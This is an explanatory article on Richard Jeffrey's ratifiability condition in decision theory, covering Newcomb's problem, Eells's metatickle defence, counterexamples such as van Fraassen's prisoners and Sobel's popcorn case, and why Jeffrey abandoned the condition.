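# Ratifiability in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, its relation to metatickles, and why Jeffrey gave it up

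## Newcomb's problem and Jeffrey's original rule

Ratifiability is a condition on rational decisions. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1926–2002) proposed it in 1983, in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*, and later gave it up. Roughly, a decision is ratifiable if it still looks best to the agent when they suppose they have made it. Jeffrey meant the condition to repair the theory of choice in the book's first edition, which gave what he came to think was the wrong answer to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor and two boxes. The philosopher Ellery Eells tried to rescue the same theory by appealing to the agent's knowledge of their own beliefs and desires, or "metatickles".

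Decision theory studies what an agent should choose given its beliefs and wants. Decision theorists represent beliefs by probabilities and wants by numerical values. They score each act by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products. The dispute over Newcomb's problem is largely about which probabilities to use in this calculation.

### Jeffrey's theory of 1965

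When Jeffrey wrote the first edition, the leading theory was that of the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1954 divided a decision into acts, states of the world and outcomes. The agent picks the act, the world supplies the state, and the two together determine the outcome. Savage expected utility weights each outcome by the plain, unconditional probability of the state:

U(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A, S)

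The sum runs over the states S, and u(A, S) is the value of doing A when S obtains. Michael Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* illustrates the formula with the choice of whether to take an umbrella. Suppose rain has probability 0.3, getting wet is worth −10, carrying an umbrella on a dry day is worth −1, and the other two outcomes are worth 0. Taking the umbrella then scores −0.7 and leaving it scores −3.

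An agent who follows this formula will always respect dominance. One act dominates another if it has the better outcome in every state, in which case it also does better on average, whatever the weights. But dominance reasoning is easy to misapply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether they are going to pass the exam or fail it, so it is better not to study. The student overlooks that studying raises the chance of passing. Savage knew of the difficulty and required the states to be independent of the acts. According to Titelbaum, Jeffrey worried that agents might not always be able to find such states, and noticed that people often describe their decisions using states that depend on what they do.

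Jeffrey's remedy was to change the weights. The desirability of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities of the states conditional on the act:

des(A) = Σ P(S | A) × des(A & S)

P(S | A) is the probability of S on the supposition that A is true, which probability theory defines as P(S & A) divided by P(A). One of Jeffrey's examples concerns nuclear deterrence. A nation is deciding whether to arm, and knows that its rival will follow its lead. In Titelbaum's figures, war is worth −100 if both sides have nuclear weapons and −50 if neither does, while peace is worth 0 with the weapons and 50 without them. Disarming dominates arming, because it has the better outcome whether or not there is war. But a believer in deterrence may put the probability of war at 0.1 if the nation arms and 0.8 if it disarms, and then arming has desirability −10 and disarming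 −30. If the probabilities of the states were the same whichever act the agent performed, Jeffrey's formula would give the same scores as Savage's, and would never favor a dominated act.

Jeffrey also dropped Savage's division between acts, states and outcomes. As James Joyce explains in the encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, Jeffrey treats all three as propositions in a single system, and the outcome of doing A in state S is the proposition "A and S". To act is to make a proposition true. It follows that agents can have probabilities for their own acts, as they do for the weather. Jeffrey's formula requires these probabilities because P(S | A) is defined as a fraction with P(A) as its denominator. Some philosophers object to them. Isaac Levi, for example, held that nobody can predict an act while still deliberating about it.

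It also follows that any proposition can have a desirability, including those the agent cannot influence. In *Decision*, a much later chapter, Jeffrey remarks that you can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing that you cannot affect the weather. Philosophers therefore describe desirability as "news value", meaning how welcome it would be to learn that the proposition is true. An act's desirability is also its news value, and the calculation would give the same result if somebody else were choosing on the agent's behalf.

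Jeffrey's theory uses no causal notions. One section of the book is titled "Our Theory Is Noncausal", and Joyce reports that Jeffrey saw this as one of the theory's main virtues. His motive was apparently economy. Some decision theorists avoid causation because they doubt that anyone has given a respectable account of it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jeffrey as simply wanting to use fewer concepts. Leaving causation out seems to do no harm in ordinary decisions. An agent who believes that arming prevents war will assign war a lower probability conditional on arming, so the formula needs no separate entry for the causal belief. According to Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey originally designed the system to handle states that depend on acts without using causally loaded concepts.

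### Newcomb's problem

Conditional probabilities reflect every correlation between act and state, whatever its source. Robert Nozick showed in 1969 how much trouble this could cause, using a problem he credited to the physicist William Newcomb.

An agent faces two boxes, a clear one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if the predictor expected the agent to take that box alone. The agent knows all of this.

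| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Taking two boxes dominates, since it pays $1,000 more in either column. The predictor has already finished, so nothing the agent does now will change what is in the box. The agent is therefore not repeating the mistake of the student, whose studying could still affect the exam.

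Jeffrey's formula nonetheless favours one box. Let the predictor be 99% reliable, in the sense that whichever act the agent performs, the probability that the predictor foresaw it is 0.99, and let dollars measure value. Then:

des(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

des(two boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Learning that you had taken one box would be very good news, because it would make you almost certain that you were about to become rich.

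The predictor doesn't have to be highly reliable. The desirability of taking one box minus that of taking both is $1,000,000 times the difference that the act makes to the probability of the million, minus $1,000. Taking one box is therefore more desirable whenever that difference exceeds 0.001, a threshold that Jeffrey himself points out. If the predictor is right 50.1% of the time, for example, one box is worth $501,000 and two boxes $500,000. So the problem can't be dismissed on the ground that nobody could predict human choices with near certainty.

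Savage expected utility gives the opposite answer. Let q be the agent's unconditional probability that the million is in the box. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × q, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. If q is 0.5, the figures are $500,000 and $501,000; if q is 0.99, they are $990,000 and $991,000.

This result depends on describing the states as "the million is there" and "the million is not there". In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Schmidtz and Wright (2008) also give a table whose columns are "the predictor is correct" and "the predictor is mistaken". Neither act dominates in that table. If the columns have probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, Savage's formula gives an expected value of $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking two. The formula therefore recommends one box with this table and two with the usual one.

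The second table is faulty because its states are not outside the agent's causal influence. Once the prediction has been made, the agent's choice settles whether it was correct. The states still pass a purely probabilistic test of independence, since the predictor is 99% likely to be correct whichever act the agent performs. Savage's formula contains no causal term, but anyone who uses it has to choose states outside the agent's influence, and Skyrms acknowledges that this takes causal judgment.

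Jeffrey's formula has no such weakness. It gives $990,000 and $11,000 on both tables because it yields the same desirability however one divides up the states. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, holds that any reasonable theory of choice must have this property. For that reason he defends Jeffrey's system as an account of rational belief and desire, though he rejects it as a guide to action. Many philosophers think the formula gives the wrong answer in Newcomb's problem.

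### Evidence or effects

Philosophers now call a case "a Newcomb problem" when an act is evidence for a state of the world that it does not cause, so that the act with the best news value is not the one with the best effects. Evidential decision theory is the view that a rational agent performs the act with the greatest desirability even in such cases. Causal decision theory is the view that a rational agent performs the act with the best expected effects and ignores what the act merely indicates.

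Robert Stalnaker made an early proposal for a causal theory in *Letter to David Lewis* (1980), which he wrote in May 1972. He replaced P(S | A) with the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, S would be the case." In Newcomb's problem the choice has no influence on the prediction, so "if I took one box, the million would be there" and "if I took two boxes, the million would be there" are each exactly as probable as the million's being there. The calculation is then equivalent to Savage's with the right states, and taking two boxes has the higher expected value by $1,000.

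Stalnaker accepted that the act is evidence about what the box contains. Someone who has taken both boxes should bet against finding the million, and someone who has taken one should bet on finding it. But choosing differently would have changed only the fair betting odds, not the contents of the box. Stalnaker thought that letting the odds guide the choice was behaving like an ostrich.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in print in 1978. Brian Skyrms and David Lewis worked out versions that average over hypotheses about what the agent cannot influence, instead of using such conditionals. In the *Preface to this edition* (2016) of Eells's book, Skyrms recalls that these soon turned out to be the same theory, given some auxiliary assumptions, and that Savage's theory, on the right reading, belongs with them.

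Defenders of taking one box usually reply that people who do so end up richer. Causal decision theorists answer that the predictor has arranged to reward irrational people, and that every winner left $1,000 behind. The one-boxers' reply is no stronger if the predictor is infallible. Someone who gets the million would still have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, so the agent is not choosing between a million and a thousand.

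Schmidtz and Wright would take one box if they could not rule out that their choice influenced the prediction, but they would take two if the opaque box became transparent. An evidential decision theorist should agree about the transparent box. Once the agent has seen inside, their probability for the million is 1 or 0 and the choice cannot change it, so taking two boxes comes out $1,000 ahead even on Jeffrey's formula. Evidential and causal decision theory disagree only while the act is still evidence about something the agent does not know.

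### Screening off

A less fantastic case shows how an act can stop being evidence. In the late 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher urged scientists to take seriously the hypothesis that smoking does not cause lung cancer, and that a gene disposes some people both to smoke and to develop the disease. Smoking does cause lung cancer, but decision theorists still use Fisher's hypothesis as an example. Imagine someone who enjoys smoking and is convinced that the hypothesis is true. For this person, continuing to smoke is bad news because it suggests they have the gene, although smoking would not harm their health if the hypothesis were true. Quitting would be good news but would do nothing to prevent cancer. Titelbaum quotes Skyrms on a similar case, where abstaining would be "a futile attempt to manipulate the cause by suppressing its symptoms".

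If Fisher had been right, smokers as a group would still get cancer more often than non-smokers. But among people with the same form of the gene, smokers would get cancer no more often than non-smokers. Smoking would predict cancer only because it is evidence about which form of the gene a person carries, so if one already knew the form, knowing whether the person smoked wouldn't improve the prediction. Philosophers say that the gene "screens off" smoking from cancer. In general, C screens off A from B if, given C, A makes no further difference to the probability of B.

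The definition uses only probabilities, which makes it attractive to someone who wants to keep causation out of decision theory. A smoker who had read their own genetic test could follow Jeffrey's formula and go on smoking, because the probability of cancer would be the same on either act and only the pleasure would differ. For a smoker who has not been tested, smoking is still a symptom of the gene, so the formula counts against smoking.

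Newcomb's problem has the same structure on the most natural way of filling in the story. Something about the agent before the prediction, such as their character or way of reasoning, leads to both the prediction and the choice. An agent who knew what that was could treat the choice as no further evidence about the opaque box, and Jeffrey's formula would then favour taking both boxes. But it is far from obvious that someone still deliberating knows this, or what would count as knowing it.

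An evidentialist could accept the formula's answer and take one box, as Paul Horwich and others have recommended, or admit causal notions into the theory, as Stalnaker and his successors did. Jeffrey wanted to do neither. Skyrms notes in the preface that Jeffrey, the architect of evidential decision theory, thought the causal theorists had the right answer to Newcomb's problem. Jeffrey therefore had to show that an agent with only probabilities and desirabilities could have good reason to take both boxes.

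## What ratifiability is and where it fails

In Newcomb's problem, people who have firmly decided to take one box already have good evidence that the million is there, and taking the box normally gives them no further evidence. Jeffrey therefore asked agents to suppose that they have decided on an act, and to compare all their options on that supposition. A decision fails this test if they would want to reverse it as soon as they had made it.

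### The definition

Jeffrey introduced ratifiability in the first chapter of the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*. He defined a ratifiable decision as a decision to perform an act "of maximum estimated desirability", given the probabilities the agent expects to have after finally deciding to perform it (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). His slogan for it was "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

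Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, makes the definition precise using only conditional probabilities. Let D(A) be the proposition that the agent's final decision is to do A. The desirability of an act B on that supposition is

des(B | D(A)) = Σ P(S | B & D(A)) × des(B & S)

and A is ratifiable if des(A | D(A)) ≥ des(B | D(A)) for every alternative B. This is Jeffrey's original formula with the supposed decision added to the condition. (Written this way, it assumes that the value of an outcome depends on what the agent does and not on what they had decided.) The formula contains no causal notions. It does need one new basic concept, as Sobel points out, since it treats decisions as distinct from acts and prior to them.

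The definition works only if the agent might decide on one act and perform another. To test a decision to take one box, the agent needs the probability of the million given that they decide on one box but take both. If the agent is certain they will carry out every decision, that condition has probability zero, so the conditional probability is undefined. Rabinowicz (1985) notes in *Om ratifikationismen* that the decision is then neither ratifiable nor unratifiable.

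Jeffrey therefore assumed that any decision might miscarry. Someone who had decided to confess to a crime could have a stroke before doing so, and someone who had decided not to confess could do so after being secretly given the "truth serum" sodium pentothal. A change of mind does not count as a miscarriage, because a final decision is one that the agent will not revise. Rabinowicz finds the assumption questionable. Someone who has finally decided to stay at home this evening might fail to do so, but it is hard to see how they could end up at the cinema without changing their mind.

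Philosophers have used ratifiability in two ways. Jeffrey defined ratificationism as the doctrine that the acts worth choosing are the ratifiable ones, and Sobel and Rabinowicz read this literally, so that ratifiability is the only test and replaces the rule of maximising desirability. Ratifiability can also serve as a filter. Wolfgang Schwarz describes a rule, popular among causal decision theorists in the early 1980s, on which the agent picks the ratifiable act with the greatest expected utility.

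The two readings differ when more than one act is ratifiable. In Skyrms's Nice Demon example, an infallible predictor rewards the agent for doing what it predicted, with a reward of 1 for Act 1 and 2 for Act 2. Each act is best supposing the agent has decided on it, so both are ratifiable and the whole-test reading permits either. On the filter reading, the agent must still choose between them, and the result depends on what the agent maximises. Act 2 has the higher desirability (2 against 1), but if the agent is 90% confident that the demon predicted Act 1, then Act 1 has the higher Savage expected utility (0.9 against 0.2).

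### Newcomb's problem again

In Newcomb's problem, only one act is ratifiable, provided that the decision screens off the act from the contents of the opaque box. Jeffrey's solution depends on this screening-off assumption. Eells made a parallel argument in which the agent's knowledge of their own beliefs and desires screens off the act from the box's contents.

Suppose again that the predictor is 99% reliable. Given a final decision for one box, the probability of the million is 0.99 whichever act follows. Given a final decision for both boxes, it is 0.01 whichever act follows. The desirabilities are then:

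| | Taking one box | Taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Given a decision for one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Given a decision for both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Only the decision to take both boxes is ratifiable. An agent who had decided on one box would do $1,000 better by taking both, while an agent who had decided on both would lose $1,000 by taking only one. Jeffrey's original rule compared the $990,000 in the top row with the $11,000 in the bottom row. The new rule compares acts only within a row, where the agent's evidence about the box stays the same.

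The result does not depend on the predictor being 99% accurate. If the decision screens off the act, every act in a row has the same weights, so an act that dominates the others must rank highest in every row. Rabinowicz concludes that ratificationism always recommends the dominant act, if there is one, as long as this assumption holds and the agent is sure they cannot influence the states.

But the assumption has to hold almost exactly. Suppose the act carries a little evidence of its own, so that the million has probability 0.99 if the agent decides on one box and takes it, and 0.98 if they decide on one box but take both. Taking one box is then worth $990,000 and taking both $981,000, so the decision for one box is ratifiable. If the act carries the same amount of evidence after a decision for both boxes, that decision is no longer ratifiable, because taking one box would be worth $20,000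 and taking both $11,000. The threshold of 0.001 that caused trouble for Jeffrey's original rule applies here too, but to the difference the act makes to the probability of the million once the decision is held fixed.

### Van Fraassen's prisoners

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested a case in which the decision leaves over a great deal. It is a variant of Jeffrey's favourite Newcomb problem, a prisoner's dilemma between two people who think alike. The police hold them separately, and each must confess or stay silent. The values for one prisoner are the years in prison with a minus sign:

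| | Other confesses | Other stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | −4 | 0 |
| Stay silent | −10 | −1 |

Confessing dominates silence, but the prisoners are so alike that each is nearly sure the other will make the same choice. Silence therefore has a desirability of about −1 and confession about −4, so Jeffrey's original rule recommends silence, which he thought was bad advice.

Ratifiability corrects it if the decision screens off the act from the other prisoner's choice. If a prisoner has decided to confess, the other will almost certainly confess too, so confessing is worth about −4 and staying silent about −10. If he has decided to stay silent, the other will almost certainly stay silent too, so confessing is worth about 0 and staying silent about −1. Confessing is better in both cases, so it is the only ratifiable choice.

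In van Fraassen's variant, whatever would make one prisoner slip would probably make the other slip in the same way. If a prisoner has decided to confess, confessing is worth about −4, because the other almost certainly confesses too. Staying silent is worth about −1, because whatever kept this prisoner silent has probably kept the other silent as well. Confession is therefore not ratifiable. If the prisoner has decided to stay silent, silence is worth about −1 and confessing about −4, because a slip into confessing would suggest that the other has also slipped. Silence is therefore ratifiable, even though it is the dominated act and the prisoners cannot influence each other. The slip matters only as evidence about the other prisoner, which is the kind of consideration Jeffrey had introduced the supposed decision to remove.

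Jeffrey called this variant the more plausible one and still thought that the prisoner should confess. Sobel doubts that it is plausible at all. A change of mind does not count as a slip, so slips must be caused by things like strokes and drugs, and it would be odd to believe that these would affect one prisoner if and only if they affected the other. This argument seems too quick for unintended confessions. Police who secretly gave one prisoner sodium pentothal might well give it to both, and then an unintended confession would be evidence that the other had confessed. That would make silence ratifiable, but it would not stop confession from being ratifiable as well. Confession would be unratifiable only if something would also silence both prisoners after they had decided to talk, and Sobel's doubt is more convincing there.

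Sobel adds that a merely possible case, however far-fetched, is enough to make the rule fail, but he prefers to rest his own objection on a more natural example about buying popcorn. Skyrms likewise treats van Fraassen's prisoners as an instance of a general problem, which is that an act can still be evidence for states it does not cause if the agent finishes deliberating without being certain what they will do.

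Joyce thinks Jeffrey need not have worried about such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that prisoners who think alike face a genuine choice because the decision screens off the act from what the other prisoner does. Eells had observed that a choice is not genuine without this screening off. By this standard, a prisoner who decides to confess and is then struck dumb has not chosen silence, and a theory of choice doesn't have to evaluate that silence as an option. This is a reasonable reply to the case of the slip. But the prisoner in van Fraassen's variant still has a decision to make, and a rule for making ratifiable decisions still leads to the wrong one. Jeffrey accepted the objection and, according to Rabinowicz, explicitly limited his rule to cases where the screening-off assumption holds.

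### Ratifiability without separate decisions

Skyrms avoids the assumption by leaving the decision out. He divides the situation into acts and states K that the agent cannot influence, and considers what the Savage expected utility of each act would be if the agent learned that they were going to perform A:

U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) × V(B & K)

V(B & K) is the value of doing B when K obtains. A is ratifiable if it maximises Savage expected utility conditional on itself, that is, if U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every alternative B.

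This definition gives the same four figures in Newcomb's problem. It also handles van Fraassen's prisoners correctly, because it uses the same weights P(K | A) for every act being compared. Given that one prisoner confesses, the other probably does too, so confession scores −4 and silence −10. The calculation does not include what would happen if the prisoner slipped.

Whether an option is ratifiable depends on how the states are chosen. With the faulty states "the predictor is correct" and "the predictor is mistaken", taking one box has the higher expected utility whichever final decision the agent supposes she has made, so one-boxing would be ratifiable and two-boxing would not. Applying the definition therefore requires the same causal judgment as applying Savage's formula.

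Skyrms concludes that ratifiability does little to keep causation out of decision theory. An agent who has already identified the states they cannot influence can simply maximise Savage expected utility. Jeffrey's definition does not depend on the choice of states, but it gives the right answers only if the decision screens off the act. Joyce also argues that the motivation for ratifiability appeals to causal relations, even where ratifiability yields the right recommendation.

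Hyun Song Shin's *A reconstruction of Jeffrey's notion of ratifiability in terms of counterfactual beliefs* (1991) reaches a more favourable result by another route. It shows that Jeffrey's theory and causal decision theory coincide under suitable formalizations and certain restrictions on the agent's beliefs.

### The road fork

Rabinowicz offers a case in which ratificationism conflicts with Savage expected utility even though the decision screens off the act. Two travellers, X and Y, want to meet. Each has come to a fork and can go left, straight on or right. They will meet only if both go straight on, or if one goes left and the other right. The road straight on has heavy tolls, and the left road is more comfortable than the right. The travellers can't communicate, wait for each other or toss a coin. For X the outcomes have these values:

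| | Y goes left | Y goes straight on | Y goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| X goes left | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| X goes straight on | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| X goes right | 1 | 0 | 0 |

X and Y are nearly psychological twins. In similar situations they have almost always made the same choice, usually to go left. X therefore thinks that Y will probably go left, but also that whatever X decides, the probability that Y will do the same is more than 0.8.

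Let X's probabilities for Y's going left, straight on and right be 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The Savage expected utilities are then 0.30 for going left, −0.40 for going straight on and 0.70 for going right. X should go right, since Y is probably going left. (Rabinowicz asks only that the probability of Y's going left be above 0.5, which is not quite enough. If it were 0.51, with 0.49 for right, going left would be worth 0.59 and going right 0.51.)

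Going right is not ratifiable, however. If X decides to go right, Y is probably going right too, and X would do better to go left. If X decides to go left, Y is probably going left, and X would do better to go right. If X decides to go straight on, Y is probably going straight on too. Going straight on is then worth more than 0.3, going left less than 0.3 and going right less than 0.2. Under ratificationism, X should therefore go straight on, which has by far the lowest Savage expected utility of the three.

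The rules give different answers because Savage's formula uses the probabilities that X has before choosing, and ratificationism uses those that X would have afterwards. This makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes is better whatever the probabilities are, but it matters at the fork, where no act is dominant.

A defender of ratifiability could object that if both travellers follow Savage, they will go right and miss each other, but if both go straight on, they will meet. Rabinowicz answers that ratificationism has the same drawback in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where it advises both prisoners to confess although both would be better off staying silent. Jeffrey was content with that result.

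A more troubling objection is that X, having decided to go right, would have good reason to believe that Y was going right too, and would regret the decision. Skyrms's analysis helps to explain its appeal. If X's beliefs change only by learning which act they will perform, a ratifiable act always maximises Savage expected utility once X has settled on it. But X knows that their choice has no influence on Y. Before choosing, X thinks that Y is probably going left, and so expects that the later belief would be false, however well justified. Rabinowicz asks why anyone should choose on the basis of a belief that they now think is false. He admits that he has no conclusive argument for either rule, but thinks that ratificationism gives the wrong answer here. In *Ratifiability and stability* (1988), he goes further and denies that the stability of a decision gives the agent any reason for or against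 it.

It is less clear that X should simply go right. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, holds that agents should act on their expected utilities only after considering all available evidence relevant to what their acts would cause, including evidence about what they are likely to do. When X notices a growing inclination to go right, X has some evidence that Y is inclined the same way, and should lower the 0.7 probability that Y goes left. But this need not lead X to go straight on. If the probabilities reached 0.55 for left and 0.45 for right, going left and going right would each be worth 0.55, and going straight on would be worth −0.5.

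### Cases with no ratifiable act

Sometimes nothing is ratifiable. Skyrms's example is a Mean Demon, who predicts what the agent will do and arranges for that act to be the harmful one:

| | Demon foresaw Act 1 | Demon foresaw Act 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | −50 | 0 |
| Act 2 | 0 | −100 |

The agent is certain that the demon has predicted correctly. Conditional on Act 1, Act 1 is worth −50 and Act 2 is worth 0. Conditional on Act 2, Act 2 is worth −100 and Act 1 is worth 0. Whichever act the agent settles on, the other looks better, so neither is ratifiable. A rule that accepts only ratifiable acts therefore gives no guidance, whether ratifiability is the whole test or only a filter.

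Letting the agent toss a coin can help if the demon can't foresee how it will land, but Skyrms notes that randomizing may carry a penalty, or that the demon may be able to predict the result. A coin doesn't help in an example of Andy Egan's, discussed by Joyce, in which someone is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. A hit is worth 10, a miss −10 and refraining 0. A brain lesion makes people miss and makes them much more likely to shoot. In Joyce's figures, the probability of having the lesion is 0.75 given that the agent shoots and 0.125 given that they refrain. Shooting is therefore worth −5 if the agent supposes they will shoot and 7.5 if they suppose they will refrain, so neither act is ratifiable. If the agent decides by a coin toss that has nothing to do with the lesion, the probability of the lesion stays at its initial 0.3. Shooting would then be worth 4, so the agent would do better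 to shoot than to leave it to the coin.

Jeffrey suspected that such problems arise only for irrational agents, whose beliefs or desires are pathological. Rabinowicz calls it a mystery why he thought so. The would-be assassin's beliefs come from statistics about how often people with and without the lesion shoot, and wanting to hit the target isn't strange. Skyrms's results give Jeffrey's suspicion some support, but only for a special kind of agent. Someone who knows that they will maximise expected utility, and knows how they would break a tie, must already be certain that they will perform a ratifiable act. Nobody facing the Mean Demon can have that much self-knowledge. But an agent who lacks it may still be perfectly rational. Skyrms suggests that if such an agent sees that no act is ratifiable, they may as well choose the one with the highest current expected utility and put up with the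 regret.

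## Ratifiability and Eells's metatickles compared

Eells thought that Jeffrey's original rule needed no repair. In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), he argued that agents who know their own beliefs and desires can maximise desirability and will then do what dominance and causal decision theory recommend in Newcomb problems.

### Eells's argument

The argument starts from the common cause that links the act to the state, such as the gene in Fisher's smoking hypothesis. Eells assumed that a common cause can make a rational agent smoke only by giving them beliefs and desires that favor smoking over the alternatives. He also assumed that the agent believes this. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) sets out the remaining steps formally. Let A be smoking, C having the gene and S getting cancer, and let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires.

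1. The gene affects smoking only through what T describes, so given T it makes no further difference: P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C).
2. The agent knows T, so P(T) = 1 and T drops out: P(A | C) = P(A | not-C).
3. Probabilistic independence is symmetric, so P(C | A) = P(C | not-A). For this agent, smoking is no longer evidence of the gene.
4. Smoking was evidence of cancer only because it was evidence of the gene, so P(S | A & T) = P(S | T).

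Jeffrey's formula now uses the same weights for both acts, and the dominant act has the greater desirability.

For example, suppose that half the population has a strong desire to smoke, and that 80% of these people carry the gene, compared with 20% of everyone else. Suppose also that 90% of people with the desire smoke and 10% of people without it do, whether or not they carry the gene. Then 74% of smokers have the gene, compared with 26% of non-smokers. But someone who knows they have the desire should put the probability of the gene at 0.8 whether they smoke or not.

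The name "metatickle" comes from an imaginary case in which an agent feels a tickle in their left little finger whenever the million is in the box. The agent could tell from the tickle whether the million was there, so their choice would give them no further evidence. Nobody can count on such a tickle, but Eells held that sophisticated agents always know their own beliefs and desires, and that this knowledge also keeps their choice from giving them further evidence.

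A common cause might instead work by changing the agent's decision rule. Eells answered that a rational agent will think this influence negligible compared with the training and genetic make-up that made them rational. He also came to rely less on assumptions about causes. In a summary on PhilArchive, Eells and Elliott Sober describe a 1986 defence that rests on the nature of rational deliberation and no longer assumes that the common cause screens off its effects from each other.

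### Repeated recalculation

Eells's 1982 argument does not explain how agents find out what T is. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, finds it unclear whether T describes the beliefs and desires that agents start with or those they acquire by deliberating. In 1984 Eells described a process in which the agent calculates desirabilities, leans towards an act, recalculates given that inclination, and continues until beliefs and inclinations settle. Eells argued that by then acts would be evidence only for what the agent thought they could cause.

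He was responding to Skyrms, who had shown in 1982 how such a process could stall. In Skyrms's model, agents grow more confident of performing whichever act currently has the higher desirability. As they become certain what they will do, the evidence that the act provides about the box shrinks to nothing. Let x be the agent's probability of taking both boxes, and suppose that the act makes a difference of 3.92x(1 − x) to the probability of the million. When the agent is evenly divided, the difference is 0.98 and taking one box is far more desirable, so x falls. The difference falls too, and when x reaches about 0.0003, the difference is about 0.001 and the two acts are equally desirable. If x fell any further, taking both boxes would look better and x would rise again. The agent therefore remains almost certain to take one box but "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts", as Skyrms put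 it. Only agents who start out almost certain that they will take both boxes end up sure of doing so.

Eells replied that deliberators also feel some urgency to act, which drives them out of indecision. As Huttegger objects, a person's tendency to rush or procrastinate is not part of their preferences between outcomes, so Eells had in effect produced a new decision theory. It is also unclear why urgency should push someone who is nearly certain of taking one box towards taking two.

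### Defence and revision

Eells conditions on something the agent knows, while Jeffrey conditions on something the agent supposes. Eells's agent discovers T and then calculates the desirability of each act once. Jeffrey's agent supposes each final decision in turn, recalculates for each one, and may not know which way they are leaning. Skyrms called Jeffrey's idea a "hypothetical version of the metatickle defense".

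Sobel classes Eells's argument as a defence of evidential decision theory and Jeffrey's as a conservative revision of it. Eells keeps the rule "maximise desirability" and argues that its critics have applied it to agents who lack relevant information about themselves. Jeffrey replaces the rule with "make ratifiable decisions".

A defence of this kind requires the agent to have a lot of self-knowledge. David Lewis granted that a fully rational agent can't face a Newcomb problem, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought that a decision theory should also guide people who can't quite tell how strong their desires are, or whose choices have other influences. Eells too wrote that a theory should be "applicable to less sophisticated agents", and suggested that this may have been part of what drew Jeffrey to ratifiability. Ratifiability does help such agents, because a smoker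 who can't judge the strength of their own craving can still suppose that they have decided to smoke. If the gene affects smoking only by affecting what people decide, the supposed decision screens off the act from the gene, and the smoker doesn't need to know how the gene works. But there may be no ratifiable act, whereas Eells's rule gives an answer whenever the desirabilities are defined.

It is hard to say exactly how much Jeffrey owed to Eells. Both published versions of the idea in the same volume of the journal *Synthese* in 1981. Jeffrey did not mention common causes in his version. He argued that people act on the beliefs and desires they have at the end of deliberation, when they already know what they have decided. Sobel presents ratifiability as a move on from Eells's defence, and Skyrms notes that Eells had discussed related ideas in 1982, the year before Jeffrey's second edition.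 Leeds (1984) discussed both philosophers in *Eells and Jeffrey on Newcomb's problem*.

Slips between decision and act cause trouble for both. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, points out that van Fraassen's prisoners, whose slips tend to coincide, are a counterexample to Eells as well as to Jeffrey. A slip does not come from the prisoner's beliefs and desires, so self-knowledge will not screen it off. Eells and Sober replied that rational agents should regard the direction of a slip as random. If a prisoner thinks that his act will match the other's whatever he decides, consulting a theory of choice has little point. Armendt accepts this for the extreme case. But slips can coincide often enough to mislead an evidential decision theorist without making anyone's act inevitable, and then deliberating is still worthwhile.

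Some philosophers have wanted to add one of the two devices to causal decision theory. Armendt discusses an example of Eells and William Harper's, in which a very reliable predictor has forecast whether the agent will choose C:

| | Predictor foresaw C | Predictor did not foresee C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

Only B is ratifiable. An agent who decided on A would wish they had chosen B, and an agent who decided on C would wish they had chosen A. Savage expected utility favours B if the probability that the predictor foresaw C is below 1/3, C if it is between 1/3 and 1/2, and A if it is above 1/2. Eells and Harper both think B is right in every case. Harper would reach this answer by first eliminating unratifiable acts, and Eells by having the agent attend to metatickles. Armendt thinks an agent who gives the forecast of C a probability of, say, 0.6 should choose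 A. If deliberation produces new evidence, the agent should use it, but there is no reason to expect that doing so will always lead to B.

### The popcorn problem

Taking both boxes is the dominant act in Newcomb's problem, so it has the greater desirability once the act stops being evidence. Sobel devised a case with no dominant act to show that this is not enough in general. Someone in a cinema would love some popcorn but is nearly sure the vendor has sold out. They believe that the word POPCORN flashes on the screen, too briefly for anyone to notice, if and only if there is popcorn. They are also nearly sure they will go for popcorn only if this signal influences them. Going would therefore be strong evidence that there is popcorn.

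Sobel gives no exact figures, but these fit the story:

| | Popcorn | No popcorn |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 | −10 |
| Stay | −5 | 0 |

Let the probability of popcorn be 0.02, the probability of going 0.01, and the probability of popcorn given going 0.95. The probability of popcorn given staying is then about 0.01. Going has a desirability of 9 and staying about −0.05, but the Savage expected utilities are −9.6 for going and −0.1 for staying. Sobel thinks it obvious that the agent should stay, since they are 98% sure there is no popcorn to buy.

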